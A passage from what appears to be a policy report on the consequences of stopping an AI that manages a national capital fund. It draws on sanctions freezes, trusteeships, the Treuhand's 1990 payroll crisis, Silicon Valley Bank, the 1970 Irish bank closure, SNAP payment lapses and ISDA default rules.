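The difference would be greatest in lending. When the LIA's bonds matured, the borrowers could raise new money from other investors, so only the fund was worse off. If a freeze stopped the illustrative fund from renewing its loans to the country's own firms, which all fall due within three years, the fund would end up with as much as 600 billion in idle cash. At 2 per cent inflation, that cash would lose about 12 billion in value a year, slightly more than one month's payments to citizens. The firms would have had to find the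 same amount, up to 600 billion, elsewhere.

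## What happens to companies when their largest owner cannot vote?

The foreign companies in which the Libyan fund held shares could carry on during its freeze because other shareholders could vote. At Fortenova, a Croatian food and retail group, the owners whose assets the EU froze in 2022 had almost half the votes. A shareholders' meeting failed within four weeks. Two years later, those owners no longer had a stake, and a shareholder that had started with 28 per cent owned nearly the whole group.

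### What shareholders decide

Directors run a company day to day and can go months without consulting the shareholders. The law reserves a few decisions for shareholders, though the list varies by country. They usually elect the directors, approve the annual accounts and choose the auditor. The company also needs their agreement to merge, to change its own rules or, in many cases, to issue new shares. If they cannot decide, the company keeps operating, but it gets into difficulty when its directors' terms run out or it needs new capital.

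A shareholder meeting's decisions are valid only if a minimum number of votes, called the quorum, is present. The Russian supermarket chain Magnit had to declare its annual meeting invalid because it lacked a quorum (Magnit, 2022). Interfax's *Rusagro holding's shareholders do not approve redomiciliation to Russian Federation* (2024) describes a meeting that the food group's holding company postponed for the same reason, but only for a week. Many companies set a lower quorum for a second attempt.

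A national capital fund would make this harder. If it held 60 per cent of a company and could not vote, the other shareholders could never reach a quorum of half of all votes. The company would have two options, both of which Fortenova tried. It could still count the fund's shares toward the total, in which case its meetings would keep failing, or exclude them and let the other shareholders decide.

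### Fortenova's failed meeting

Fortenova has annual revenue of more than €5 billion and employs more than 47,000 people, according to CMS's *SBK Art's request to initiate inquiry proceedings at Fortenova denied* (2023). A Dutch foundation held the shares of its top company and issued depositary receipts that carried the dividends and votes. SBK Art, a subsidiary of the Russian state bank Sberbank, held 41.82 per cent of the receipts, and another Russian bank, VTB, held 7.27 per cent through its European arm. Open Pass, a company led by the Croatian businessman Pavao Vujnovac, held 27.52 per cent, and smaller investors held the rest.

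The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Restrictive measures in respect of Russia* (2026) describes what happened after the EU sanctioned Sberbank in July 2022. The foundation called a meeting for 18 August and announced that sanctioned holders could not vote. SBK Art tried to vote anyway, in person and online, but the foundation kept it out. The meeting then had no quorum. The frozen receipts made up 49.09 per cent of the total, so holders of at most 50.91 per cent could attend. If the quorum had been half of all receipts, for example, holders of more than 98 per cent of the unfrozen receipts would have had to attend.

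The foundation called another meeting for 30 August and a third for 8 September. On 6 September, a judge in Amsterdam ruled that SBK Art could vote until the end of the year, and the foundation cancelled the third meeting. An appeal court overturned that ruling on 29 December, by which time it had been unclear for more than four months who could vote.

In January 2023 Open Pass proposed changes to the foundation's rules to confirm that the frozen owners had no influence. The changes passed with 78 per cent of the votes, but CMS point out that only 30 per cent of the votes not cast by Open Pass were in favour. These figures imply that Open Pass cast about 69 per cent of all the votes. That is more than its share of the unfrozen receipts, because the holders of about a fifth of those receipts did not vote.

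### Auditors, lenders and the sale

By then Fortenova could not find an auditor willing to sign its accounts, and its software supplier SAP was thinking of leaving, because both were worried about the Russian banks' influence. SBK Art asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, to open an inquiry. The court agreed that the new rules were permanent and that they gave Open Pass a decisive vote on key decisions while the sanctions lasted. It still refused to open an inquiry, because doing so might suggest that the banks had influence after all, which could threaten the company's survival.

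Fortenova next had to repay a bond of about €1.2 billion, due in September 2023. It approached banks and the bond market without success, and no investor made an offer for the group. Its main creditor, HPS Investment Partners, eventually agreed to refinance the debt, but only until November 2024. HPS took a one-off charge of 6.75 per cent, or between €74 million and €81 million, which added 5.4 percentage points a year to the interest when spread over the new bond's 15 months. It also required Fortenova to start looking into a sale of its agriculture division.

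It is unclear how much of this cost was due to the frozen owners. Before the vote on the deal, Fortenova said that the charge "partly reflects" their presence, according to N1's *Fortenova may have to refinance its debt* (2023). Afterwards it blamed them for the whole charge, as N1's *Fortenova Group shareholders approve bond refinancing* reports. The first version seems more believable, since interest rates had risen for everyone. But Fortenova was trading well, and its net debt was only 3.5 times its adjusted operating profit, its best ratio ever, so ownership was probably a large part of why lenders stayed away.

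In December 2023 the holders who could vote approved a sale of the whole group to a new company without the frozen owners. SeeNews reported that 97 per cent of those voting were in favour, and cited media reports that Open Pass would own at least 54 per cent of the new company. When the sale was completed in July 2024, Open Pass owned 93.78 per cent, according to Just Food. Every unfrozen holder could move its stake to the new company, invest more or take cash. Just over 80 of them stayed, together holding 6.22 per cent.

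The banks then resumed lending to Fortenova. In October 2025, Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm that advised the lenders, announced a €550 million refinancing of the company by UniCredit and its Croatian subsidiary, Zagrebačka banka. This fits Fortenova's claim that its owners had been the obstacle, although lending conditions may also have improved.

Stopping an AI fund manager would not have all of these effects. Auditors and lenders avoided Fortenova because they feared sanctions, and a company whose majority owner had switched off a faulty AI would not carry that risk. Its lenders might still hesitate because they could not tell who would control the company next year. Of the effects at Fortenova, only the failed quorum and the shift of control would apply to the fund, because they result from missing votes alone.

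### The frozen owner's objections

Saif Alketbi, a businessman from the United Arab Emirates, says he bought SBK Art from Sberbank in October 2022. The EU added SBK Art itself to its sanctions list that December. Alketbi wanted to buy Fortenova himself. He denies that SBK Art is a proxy for Sberbank, according to Coyne (2023) in *Fortenova sale plans challenged by shareholder SBK Art*.

In *Saif Alketbi Promises to Resist Further Attempts by Fortenova Management*, a 2023 press release from his advisers, TA Advisory, Alketbi accused the managers of using the debt as a pretext. He said they had set deadlines too short for any outside bidder, so that the best assets would go to a single shareholder "without any due process". An Amsterdam court refused to block a sale, but Alketbi said it accepted that SBK Art could claim compensation.

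The complaint about control was reasonable, although Alketbi had an obvious interest in the outcome. A small investor, Sandglass Capital Advisors, had raised it too, and the Enterprise Chamber had doubts about how much power Open Pass was gaining. Still, the Dutch courts repeatedly ruled against Alketbi's side. ESM Magazine counted four defeats by the end of 2023 and reported that all the unfrozen holders got identical terms.

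The frozen owner kept its claim to the money. Of the €380.5 million in sale proceeds for the owners, the company put €165 million, or about 43 per cent, into a blocked account for Sberbank, which was close to the size of the stake. But SBK Art had no say in whether to sell, to whom or at what price, and the buyer held more than half of the receipts that carried a vote on the deal.

### The arithmetic of a silent vote

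If a company excludes a fraction *f* of its votes from the count, a shareholder with a fraction *s* of all the votes controls *s*/(1 − *f*) of those that remain. At Fortenova *f* was 0.4909, so Open Pass, with 27.52 per cent of all the votes, gained a majority of about 54 per cent (0.2752/0.5091) without buying any more receipts.

When the illustrative fund cannot vote its 60 per cent, a shareholder with 21 per cent of the company holds 52.5 per cent of the remaining votes (0.21/0.40). Any stake above 20 per cent gives control. In a firm worth 10 billion, such a stake would cost a little over 2 billion, whereas before the stop no investor could have bought control at any price unless the fund agreed to sell. If a fifth of the remaining votes were not cast, as at Fortenova, just over 16 per cent would be enough.

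Some firms would have no other large shareholder. Control of these firms would pass to any alliance the small shareholders could form. If they could not agree, the directors would stay in control and nobody could remove them.

The results of such votes would last after the fund got its own votes back. Suppose a temporary majority has the company issue new shares equal to a fifth of the existing ones, and other investors buy them all. A fund that held 60 of every 100 shares would then hold 60 of every 120 and lose its majority. Many countries let existing shareholders buy new shares first, but this right is of little use to a fund that cannot invest. A stop of a few weeks would usually be too short for all this to happen, but if it overlapped with the season for annual meetings, other shareholders could elect boards without the fund.

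### Why the EU's freeze includes votes

SBK Art took its case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a freeze of funds covers. On 12 March 2026, in case C-465/24, the Court ruled that a freeze "absolutely and unconditionally" bars the holder from attending or voting at a shareholders' meeting. By then, the owners whose assets were frozen had been out of Fortenova for more than a year and a half.

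EU law counts shares and depositary receipts as funds. A freeze must prevent any use of funds that would change their amount, ownership or character, among other things. The Court reasoned that voting uses the receipts, and that the resulting decisions affect how the company works and so, at least indirectly, what it and the frozen receipts are worth. A looser reading would weaken the freeze, which is meant to limit as far as possible what anyone can do with the assets.

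The Court treated the vote as part of the share, rejecting SBK Art's argument that a vote is a separate "economic resource". Under SBK Art's approach, the authorities would have to check each time whether voting would bring the owner money, goods or services. Akin Gump's *Court of Justice Delivers Landmark Rulings on Freezing of Voting Rights* (2026) notes that the Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had also treated votes as a separate resource, but thought they should be fully frozen.

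A strict rule makes sense because an owner barred from trading could otherwise use its votes to get around the ban. But the rule also blocks harmless votes, such as approving an auditor. If a government froze a national capital fund under a law like this one, replacing the AI with a person would not restore the fund's votes.

A second judgment from the same day, in case C-84/24, could matter even more. According to Akin Gump, the Court held that an owner with 50 per cent of a company is presumed to control the company's own funds, so those funds are frozen too. The company can challenge the presumption before the authorities and in court. The illustrative fund owns 60 per cent of every firm in the country, so a freeze on the fund would also freeze every firm's bank accounts until that firm showed that the fund did not control its money. A government that wanted to stop the fund's manager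 would therefore have to avoid this kind of order.

### Who could vote instead?

Someone else could vote the fund's shares, or a rule could settle the vote in advance. Suppose one shareholder holds 21 per cent of a company and supports a proposal, the other private shareholders hold 19 per cent and oppose it, and the fund holds the remaining 60 per cent. Whether the proposal passes depends on how the company treats the fund's votes.

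| Treatment of the fund's 60% | Votes in favour | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded from the count | 52.5% | The 21% shareholder |
| Split in proportion to the other votes | 52.5% | The 21% shareholder |
| All cast with the majority of the others | 81% | The 21% shareholder, even more |
| Cast by an independent trustee | 21% or 81% | The trustee |
| Cast by a government trustee | 21% or 81% | The government |
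| Cast under a fixed default rule | 21% or 81% | Usually the existing directors |

Splitting the fund's votes in the same proportion as the other shareholders' votes solves the quorum problem, because all of the fund's shares count as present. But the other shareholders still decide the result, as they would if the fund had abstained. This may suit a fund with small stakes, like Norway's, but not one with majority stakes.

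Casting all the owner's votes with the majority is worse. The United States accepted such a rule in its settlement with En+, a Russian energy and metals group that controls the aluminium producer Rusal. The US Treasury had sanctioned both companies in April 2018 because Oleg Deripaska controlled them. Hogan Lovells' *Russia sanctions* (2018) sets out the terms for lifting the sanctions. Deripaska had to cut his stake in En+ from about 70 per cent to 44.95 per cent, and could vote no more than 35 per cent. A trust would take any votes above that limit and had to cast them the same way as the majority of shares not owned by Deripaska.

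The trust at En+ had at most about 10 per cent of the votes, so the rule could tip a close decision but seldom create a large majority. If the fund held 60 per cent, the same rule would turn a narrow win among the other shareholders into an 81 per cent majority. That is usually enough to approve even a merger, which the fund could normally block.

En+ also used trustees with more freedom. En+ Group (2019) announced that an independent American trustee would vote the shares VTB had taken over as collateral, and that a similar arrangement would cover shares Deripaska had given to a charitable foundation. Independent directors took eight of the 12 board seats. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in January 2019, less than ten months after imposing them. The companies kept their other shareholders and went on trading. Deripaska lost control but remained a large owner, with his dividends blocked.

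An independent trustee keeps the majority stake together, so no other shareholder can take over the company just because the fund cannot vote. The trustee has a great deal of power, and somebody has to choose and supervise it. For one group of companies, the Treasury demanded monthly certifications, quarterly reports and access to the minutes of board meetings. A trustee for a national capital fund would have to vote in every large firm in the country, so the fund's owners would probably need to appoint several trustees and divide the companies among them.

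On 16 September 2022 the German government appointed the Bundesnetzagentur, its energy and network regulator, as trustee of two German subsidiaries of Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. Business partners were leaving the subsidiaries that year because of their Russian ties. Together the subsidiaries hold 54.17 per cent of the PCK refinery in Schwedt and smaller stakes in two other refineries, according to OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw. The Schwedt refinery supplies most of Berlin's fuel.

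Rosneft still owns its German subsidiaries but cannot give them instructions. The trustee votes Rosneft's shares, appoints the managing directors and must approve any disposal of the companies' assets. Bundesnetzagentur's *Hinweise zu Rosneft Deutschland GmbH und RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* (2026), a letter to banks and business partners, assures them that the companies are meeting their payments and urges them to carry on as usual. It also explains that the trusteeship justifies an exception to EU sanctions, which would otherwise ban business with the companies. Fortenova had no such trustee, and its partners had to judge for themselves whether the frozen owners still had influence.

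Until this year, the trusteeship lasted six months at a time. The repeated renewals created uncertainty about the Schwedt refinery (The Express Tribune, 2026), so in February 2026 the government ordered a new trusteeship with no fixed end date. Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* states that it will last as long as its legal conditions are met, including the EU's ban on business with the companies. Unlike Libya's freeze, it is therefore tied to its original cause, and the government would need a new order to continue it for a different reason.

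A trustee can keep a business running for years without being able to settle its future. Rosneft called the first trusteeship an expropriation, according to Harici, a Turkish news site, but Germany's Federal Administrative Court upheld it in March 2023. Rosneft sued again in March 2026. osna.fm's *Rosneft Sues German Government Over Control of PCK Refinery* reports that Michael Kellner, a Green member of parliament, thought actually expropriating the company would have been legally safer. The new case is now on hold, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026). The refinery has kept running, but MOZ's *PCK in Schwedt* (2026) describes the unsettled ownership as holding back investment in the town.

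A government trustee would be the easiest kind to appoint for a national capital fund, but also the most dangerous to leave in place. The German regulator took over two companies in one industry, but a ministry that voted 60 per cent of every firm's shares could choose the boards of newspapers, banks and the government's own suppliers. The prospect of that power would also give it a motive to declare an emergency.

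A fixed default rule would give nobody this discretion. The owners could decide that, during a stop, the fund votes to reappoint the existing directors and auditor, approves accounts the auditor has signed, and opposes mergers, new shares and changes to the company's rules. Meetings would have their quorum, and no other shareholder could take control. None of the cases here tested such a rule. The trust at En+ followed an instruction fixed in advance, but that instruction made its vote depend on how the other shareholders voted.

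The existing directors would gain the most, because they would have 60 per cent of the votes behind them and nobody could remove them, however badly they performed. That seems acceptable for one season of annual meetings but not for several years. The rule could also ruin a company that urgently needed new capital, since the fund would vote against issuing the shares that might save it. Somebody with the authority to make an exception would have to be available before the company ran out of money.

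## Would workers, suppliers and citizens still be paid?

A company can usually wait months for a shareholders' vote, but its staff expect their wages on payday. Many firms borrow to cover wages because they pay for work and materials well before customers pay for the goods. If a national capital fund were the country's main lender, stopping its manager could leave firms short of money for wages even while customers were still buying.

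### How firms cover the gap

Suppose a furniture maker spends 100,000 a day. Its timber and unfinished tables sit in the workshop for 30 days on average, and the shops that buy the tables pay 45 days after delivery. Its suppliers give it 30 days to pay. The time between paying out and being paid, which accountants call the cash conversion cycle, is therefore 30 + 45 − 30 = 45 days, and the firm has about 4.5 million tied up at any moment. The true figure is higher because staff, unlike suppliers, will not wait 30 days to be paid.

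Some of this money usually comes from a credit line, which lets the firm borrow and repay as it likes up to a limit. The firm might draw a million just before payday and pay it back when the shops settle their bills. It can also borrow a fixed sum for a few months or years and take out a new loan when the old one falls due. Large companies do much the same by selling short-term debt to investors.

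If the lender stops, a firm that relies on its credit line for wages will struggle to pay them at the next payday, which is at most a month away and often only a week or two. A firm with a fixed loan may not be affected until the loan falls due, when it owes the whole sum at once. To repay 4.5 million, the furniture maker would have to stop buying timber, sell its stock and wait for the shops to pay, and by then it would have more or less closed.

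The illustrative fund's 600 billion of loans fall due evenly over three years, so about 50 billion, or 8.3 per cent, would come due during a three-month stop. If all the lending were in fixed loans, most firms could carry on for some time, but if many firms also relied on the fund for credit lines, those firms would all run into difficulty within the same month.

Firms with cash in the bank can keep paying for a while. The JPMorgan Chase Institute (2016), in *Cash Is King*, studied the accounts of 597,000 small American businesses and found that the median firm could cover 27 days of its usual spending if no money came in. A quarter of the firms could cover fewer than 13 days. Cash should last longer when only a lender stops, because customers go on paying, but some of those customers are firms that borrow from the same lender and may have trouble paying.

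### East Germany in July 1990

The Treuhandanstalt, or Treuhand, is the closest real case of one owner being responsible for most of an economy's wages. The agency took over East Germany's state firms in 1990 to sell, restructure or close them. According to Allen (2023), in *Investing Foreigners in Eastern Germany*, it held 8,500 firms with more than four million employees, nearly half of all employment in the east. Accounts of the summer of 1990 usually give about 8,000 firms.

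On 1 July the West German Deutsche Mark replaced the East German mark. The changeover went smoothly for individuals. About 24.7 million accounts switched overnight, according to the Bundesbank's *German monetary union*, and people queued outside the banks for their first notes.

Firms had a harder time. Busch explains in *Die Währungsunion am 1. Juli 1990* that wages converted at one to one, but most balances and debts converted at two to one. Suppose a factory had a million marks in the bank and a monthly wage bill of 500,000. It could pay two months' wages on Saturday but only one month's on Sunday. The debts it owed and was owed also halved, but it now had to pay market interest on what it owed.

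Mattfeldt, in *Die gesamtwirtschaftliche Liquiditätsklemme der DDR-Wirtschaft*, argues that the whole East German economy was short of money for everyday payments. In 1989 West Germany had about DM 430 billion in cash and current accounts and a yearly output of DM 2.2 trillion, or about one mark for every five marks of output. At that rate East Germany, with an output of about DM 240 billion, needed about DM 48 billion. The total for the two countries rose by only about DM 20 billion in the third quarter of 1990, which is a rough estimate of what East Germany had, assuming that West Germans' balances did not change. East German households had plenty in savings accounts, but factories could not use that money to pay wages.

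The East German government had foreseen the problem. Pohl, the economics minister, told parliament, the Volkskammer (1990), that commercial banks would need a guarantee against default and that only the Treuhand could give one. At another sitting, he explained that the state had to pool its assets so it could borrow against them.

A written answer to a member of the Volkskammer, about a week before the changeover, describes the scheme. Deutsche Kreditbank, which had taken over business from the old state bank, normally lent only to firms that could show good prospects for their products and enough earnings to repay, and many could not. For July, the bank was willing to lend to firms that drew up a statement of their cash position, because the Treuhand would guarantee all the loans together. The firms had to repay them soon and from their own resources. Nobody had yet settled what would happen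 from August.

By then the Treuhand owned the borrowers, guaranteed their debts and had become the majority owner of the bank that lent to them. The guarantee had value because West Germany's finance ministry stood behind it. Without that backing, it would have been worth little if the firms all got into trouble together, because its guarantor owned them.

According to Mattfeldt, 7,500 of the 8,000 firms applied for a total of DM 23.5 billion. They received about DM 10 billion, or 43 per cent of what they requested. They spent almost DM 8 billion of it on wages, about DM 2,000 for each of the four million employees, which left only about DM 2 billion for suppliers and everything else.

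East Germany's government deliberately put wages first. In a later budget debate in the Volkskammer, a speaker said the government's one goal around the changeover had included paying wages and salaries. Suppliers had to wait for their money, and unpaid suppliers soon fail to pay their own suppliers. When firms cancelled orders to save cash, others ran out of parts and stopped production. Mattfeldt recalls that soon after the changeover, people began to call East Germany "the land of unpaid bills".

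Many of these firms were not expected to fail. The Volkskammer heard that the economics ministry had surveyed 1,534 of them in May and projected that 32 per cent were profitable, 54 per cent would make losses but were worth restructuring, and 14 per cent were at risk of bankruptcy. If those shares held for all 8,000 firms, about 2,560 were profitable and 5,440 were not. Even if all 5,440 applied for credit, at least 2,060 of the 7,500 applicants must have been profitable. A sound business can evidently need emergency cash when its usual sources dry up, although the May projection may have been too hopeful.

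The DM 23.5 billion probably overstates what firms needed, since they had reason to ask for more than that when the Treuhand would cover their debts. Mattfeldt thinks the credits were far too small, but worked in the East German economics ministry at the time and is not a neutral source. Some of the money also covered losses, because East Germans had started buying western goods and many firms were losing customers as well as cash. Stopping an AI fund manager would not take away firms' customers, at least at first, so loans to carry firms through the stop would be more likely to be repaid.

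East Germany's officials could act quickly once they had a guarantee or a promise. On 9 July, the finance ministry told the farmers' co-operative bank that it would have DM 500 million in August. The finance minister, Romberg, told the Volkskammer that this let the bank lend up to that amount in July. Two days later, according to another Volkskammer record, he released a whole month's farm funds at once. Even so, he acknowledged that there might have been delays later in the payment chain.

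A stopped fund might keep payrolls going in the same way. Its owners could promise ordinary banks in advance that the fund would repay any loans they made to cover wages during a stop. The banks would need to believe that the fund could repay them, and they would not believe this if the government had frozen the fund itself.

Repeated emergency credit solved the immediate problem but added to the burden later, as a speaker in the Volkskammer objected. The firms paid market interest even though the state bore the risk. The law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1990), records an increase in the Treuhand's borrowing limit from DM 17 billion to as much as DM 25 billion.

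The Treuhand made the shortage worse by breaking up the large groups that East German factories belonged to. Members of a group had settled many of their debts on paper, without moving any money. When the Treuhand broke up the glass group Technisches Glas, for example, its 12 businesses became 18 separate companies that had to pay each other in cash. An AI that ran most of a country's firms might well offset their debts in the same way, since that saves cash. If it did, the firms would need much more cash on the day the AI was stopped.

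### Silicon Valley Bank's payrolls

The American authorities had only a weekend to prepare when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, compared with the Treuhand's months. The bank served technology start-ups, many of which kept all their money there. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday 9 March, and California's regulator closed the bank the next morning.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, took over the bank. It promised customers their insured money, up to $250,000 each, by Monday. But 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's later review. The FDIC offered a part payment on these within the next week but did not say how large it would be.

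A start-up with 50 employees can easily spend more than $250,000 on one payroll, and many start-ups had wages due on the 15th. Rippling, which handles payroll for other firms, had been sending wages through Silicon Valley Bank. It switched to JPMorgan Chase that Friday, but some of its customers' employees were paid late. The online marketplace Etsy warned some sellers that their money would be delayed.

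Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organised a petition asking the government to step in. It said that a third of the affected start-ups in its network had no other bank account and would be unable to run payroll in the next 30 days. The petitioners wanted their money back, so they had reason to exaggerate, but the basic problem was real.

On Sunday evening, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that all depositors could have all their money on Monday morning, after a closure of one weekend. The FDIC moved the business to a temporary bank, which said it would also honour existing credit lines.

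The authorities managed this because the law already let them protect uninsured depositors when a failure threatened the wider system, and because the FDIC had staff whose job was to close banks. Nobody had to decide which start-ups deserved help, because the deposits already belonged to them. Renewing a loan takes more judgement. A rescuer standing in for a national capital fund would have to decide which of thousands of unfamiliar firms to lend to, unless it extended every loan for a few weeks.

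The regulator also closed the bank at the end of the working week, which left a weekend to arrange wage payments. A government that discovered a dangerous fault in an AI fund manager on a Tuesday could not count on having that time.

### How Ireland managed without its main banks

Ireland's main banks closed on 1 May 1970 in a dispute with their staff and did not reopen until 17 November. Trade went on for those six and a half months, largely on cheques that nobody could cash. A stopped lender may therefore be less dangerous than the German and American cases suggest.

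A cheque is a written instruction to a bank to pay someone. Normally the recipient takes it to a bank, which collects the money from the writer's account. During the closure people kept the cheques or signed them over to others as payment, so one cheque might pass between several people. In *Money in an Economy Without Banks* (1978), the economist Antoin Murphy describes how cheques came to serve as money. People had written about £5 billion of cheques by the end of the closure, and the banks needed until February 1971 to work through the backlog.

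Murphy's explanation is that people knew whom to trust. Ireland had about three million inhabitants, some 12,000 shops and 11,000 pubs, and shopkeepers and publicans knew a good deal about their customers' finances. They also took in cash that they could not deposit, so they could exchange it for cheques from employers who needed notes for wages. A few smaller banks stayed open, and people had some practice because the banks had closed for nearly three months in 1966.

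The Irish lost the system for moving money, but they still had their salaries, savings and businesses, and everyone expected the banks to reopen and honour good cheques. A publican who accepted a teacher's cheque was relying on the teacher still having a job in the autumn, which was very likely.

If the AI fund manager were stopped, banks could still move money, but a firm whose loan had fallen due would have no money to pay its suppliers. Even a supplier who knew the firm's owner well might not know whether the fund would renew the loan. East German suppliers in 1990 similarly could not tell which of their customers would survive, and unpaid bills soon spread from firm to firm.

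The Irish experience is more encouraging if the fund's owners can remove that doubt. If they announce on the first day that all existing loans will continue and that a new manager will start within a month, a supplier has good reason to wait, as the publican did, and a bank has reason to lend. Without such a promise, personal trust would not be enough, especially between firms in distant cities that have never met.

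The methods are also dated, because in many countries hardly anyone writes cheques now and most employers pay wages electronically. Firms can still let each other pay late, but a household cannot easily sign over a promise of wages to a supermarket.

### When citizens live on the fund's payments

So far the people at risk have been employees. If AI did most of the work and few people earned wages, citizens would depend on the fund's payments as they now depend on wages. A stop on payment day would affect every household at once.

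Poorer Americans faced a similar interruption in payments in November 2025. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 42 million people, or one American in eight, buy food. It pays about $8 billion a month, around $190 a person. The federal government shut down on 1 October because Congress had not agreed on funding. SNAP paid October's benefits as usual but missed payments in November for the first time in its history.

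The Department of Agriculture had about $4.65 billion in a contingency fund, enough to cover more than half a month's benefits, but argued that it could not lawfully use the money to pay them. On 31 October two federal judges ruled against the department. It then offered to pay half the usual maximum, and soon raised that to 65 per cent. When a judge ordered full payment by 7 November, some states sent the money within hours. The Supreme Court suspended the order that night, and the department told those states to undo the payments.

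The shutdown ended on 12 November and full payments resumed over the next few days. By then nearly two-thirds of the states had paid only part of the benefits or none, according to an Associated Press count. States spread their payments over the month, so a family due to be paid on the 1st might have waited almost two weeks, while one due on the 20th had no delay.

Food banks reported longer queues, though these don't measure how much less people ate. Evidence from ordinary months suggests that many recipients have very little to fall back on. *Is There a Daily Discount Rate?* (Shapiro, 2005) found that recipients' calorie intake fell by 10 to 15 per cent between one monthly payment and the next. People already eating less by the end of the month would struggle to wait another two weeks.

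Better-off households cope with a short delay more easily. Gelman, Kariv and colleagues (2020), in *How Individuals Respond to a Liquidity Shock*, studied government employees during the 2013 shutdown, when one pay cheque was 40 per cent smaller than usual and the rest arrived within two weeks. The employees' spending fell sharply in the meantime, partly because they postponed mortgage and credit card payments, so their consumption fell less than their spending.

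These employees had secure jobs, and their creditors had other customers who were paying on time. If every citizen put off the rent or mortgage in the same week, landlords and banks would run short of money too. Shops would sell less, and their suppliers would need more credit just when the fund had stopped lending. Similarly, in East Germany in 1990, people who feared for their jobs held on to their money, which Mattfeldt argues made the firms' cash shortage worse.

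The SNAP episode also shows that a partial payment can take longer to arrange than a full one. The department told the court that some states would need weeks or even months to reprogram their systems for reduced benefits. The states that paid in full could use the amounts already on file. A fund that wanted to keep paying during a stop would do best to repeat last month's payment and correct any errors later.

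### How long could each be interrupted?

The tolerable interruption is how long a function can be stopped before the harm becomes serious. Nobody has measured it for a fund like this one. The estimates below are judgements based on the cases above, and they assume that the stop comes without warning and nobody is ready to take over.

| What stops | Who is affected first | Tolerable interruption |
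|---|---|---|
| Credit lines | Firms that need them for the next payroll | A few days |
| Loan renewals, with repayment still due | Firms whose loans mature that week | A few days |
| Loan renewals, with all loans extended | Firms that need more than they already owe | One to three months |
| Loans for new projects | Firms that planned to expand | Several months |
| Payments that top up wages | Households with little saved | One to two weeks |
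| Payments that replace wages | Most households | A day or two past the due date |

The overall figures for credit lines and maturing loans understate the problem because some firms would need money that week. Less than 1 per cent of the illustrative fund's loans would mature in the first week, but those borrowers' suppliers would already be waiting to be paid. Firms with 27 days of cash might last until the next payday, but a quarter of small businesses have enough cash for less than half that time.

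Extending every loan automatically would help most, because no firm would have to repay a loan during the stop. Some bad borrowers would keep the money longer than they should, but over a month or two this would probably cost the fund far less than pushing sound firms into default. After that, the losses would mount, and growing firms would start to run short of cash because their wage bills rise before their sales do.

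Because payments go out only once a month, the timing of a stop matters more than its length. Households that live entirely on the fund would be less able to cope with a late payment than the federal employees of 2013, who still received most of their pay. A two-week delay would leave many of these households without money for food or rent.

Repeating last month's payments doesn't require an AI, so a separate paying agent with a reserve could make them while the manager was off. One month's payments would take 10 billion, a third of one per cent of the fund's shares. The agent would also need clear legal authority to spend the money without asking anyone. The Department of Agriculture had enough in reserve to cover more than half of November's benefits, but families still waited while the courts decided whether it could use the money.

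## What can the fund's counterparties do when it stops performing?

When the fund misses a payment, citizens can do little but wait, while a bank that has a financial contract with the fund can end it and sell whatever the fund has pledged, sometimes within days. The bank can do this even if the fund is wealthy and its owners believe the stop is only a pause.

### The contracts of a large owner

Large investors use derivatives, contracts whose value depends on a price or an interest rate, to hedge against losses. If the fund has agreed to pay for foreign turbines next year, it might buy a contract that gains value when the foreign currency rises. As prices move, the losing side hands over collateral, usually cash or government bonds, to cover what it would owe if the contract ended now. A demand for more collateral is called a margin call.

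The fund might also borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos. It sells a bond to a bank and promises to buy it back a few days later at a slightly higher price, so in effect the bank makes a loan secured by the bond. In securities lending, the fund lends out shares for a fee and holds collateral, which it must give back when the borrower returns the shares. The fund may also have guaranteed the debts of firms it owns or promised to pay for a project in instalments.

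A builder who isn't paid an instalment can stop work and sue, but that takes months. Counterparties to hedges, repos and securities loans can act within days, so these contracts matter most at the start of a stop. All of the contracts stay in force after the AI is switched off, just as Knight Capital still held its positions after it stopped its faulty program.

### A missed margin call, step by step

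For privately negotiated derivatives, banks and investors usually sign the *2002 Master Agreement*, a standard form from the industry's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA). Royal Bank of Canada used the form for an interest-rate contract dated 5 June 2026.

Suppose the illustrative fund has two hedges with one bank. It has lost 5 billion on the currency hedge and gained 2 billion on the interest-rate hedge, so on balance it owes the bank 3 billion. It has already pledged bonds worth 2.5 billion. The owners switch off the AI on Sunday. On Monday the bank asks for another 0.5 billion in bonds, and nobody sends them.

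On Tuesday the bank gives notice of the failure. For an ordinary missed payment, the fund would have until the end of the next business day to pay. Collateral agreements can set their own grace period, but this example assumes the same one. The 1992 version of the form allowed three business days, according to Mondaq's *The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement*. During the grace period, the bank can withhold anything it owes the fund.

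By Thursday the grace period is over and the missed margin call has become an event of default. The bank can end every contract under the agreement that day, including the interest-rate hedge on which the fund was making money.

The bank itself then calculates what it would cost to replace the contracts, though it must act in good faith and use commercially reasonable methods. Suppose it would have to pay 5.2 billion to replace the currency hedge and would receive 1.9 billion for replacing the interest-rate hedge. The net cost is 3.3 billion, of which the bank recovers 2.5 billion by selling the bonds. The fund must pay the remaining 0.8 billion on the day the bank reports the figure to it. If it pays late, it also owes interest at the bank's own funding cost plus one percentage point.

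The fund was never short of assets, since 0.8 billion is less than 0.03 per cent of the value of its shares. But when it restarts, it has no hedges and must buy new ones from banks that have just seen it default.

If the bank ends a repo with the fund because of a default, it can also end its derivatives with the fund. An optional clause lets the bank do the same if the fund defaults on more than an agreed amount of money borrowed from anyone else. Royal Bank of Canada and its counterparty left that clause out of their June contract, so the fund could try to negotiate the same.

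If the fund had pledged company shares instead of bonds, a default would let banks sell the shares, and the votes attached to them, to anyone. If the fund owned 60 per cent of a firm worth 10 billion, losing shares worth 1 billion would cut its stake to 50 per cent and end its majority.

### When a pause counts as a default

The fund's owners might hope that an emergency would excuse them. ISDA's form does excuse some missed payments, but only briefly.

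| What happens | Category in the agreement | When the other side can end the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| The owners switch off the AI and nobody pays | Failure to pay | Once a business day has passed after notice |
| A new law forbids the payment | Illegality | After three business days, or at once if collateral is due |
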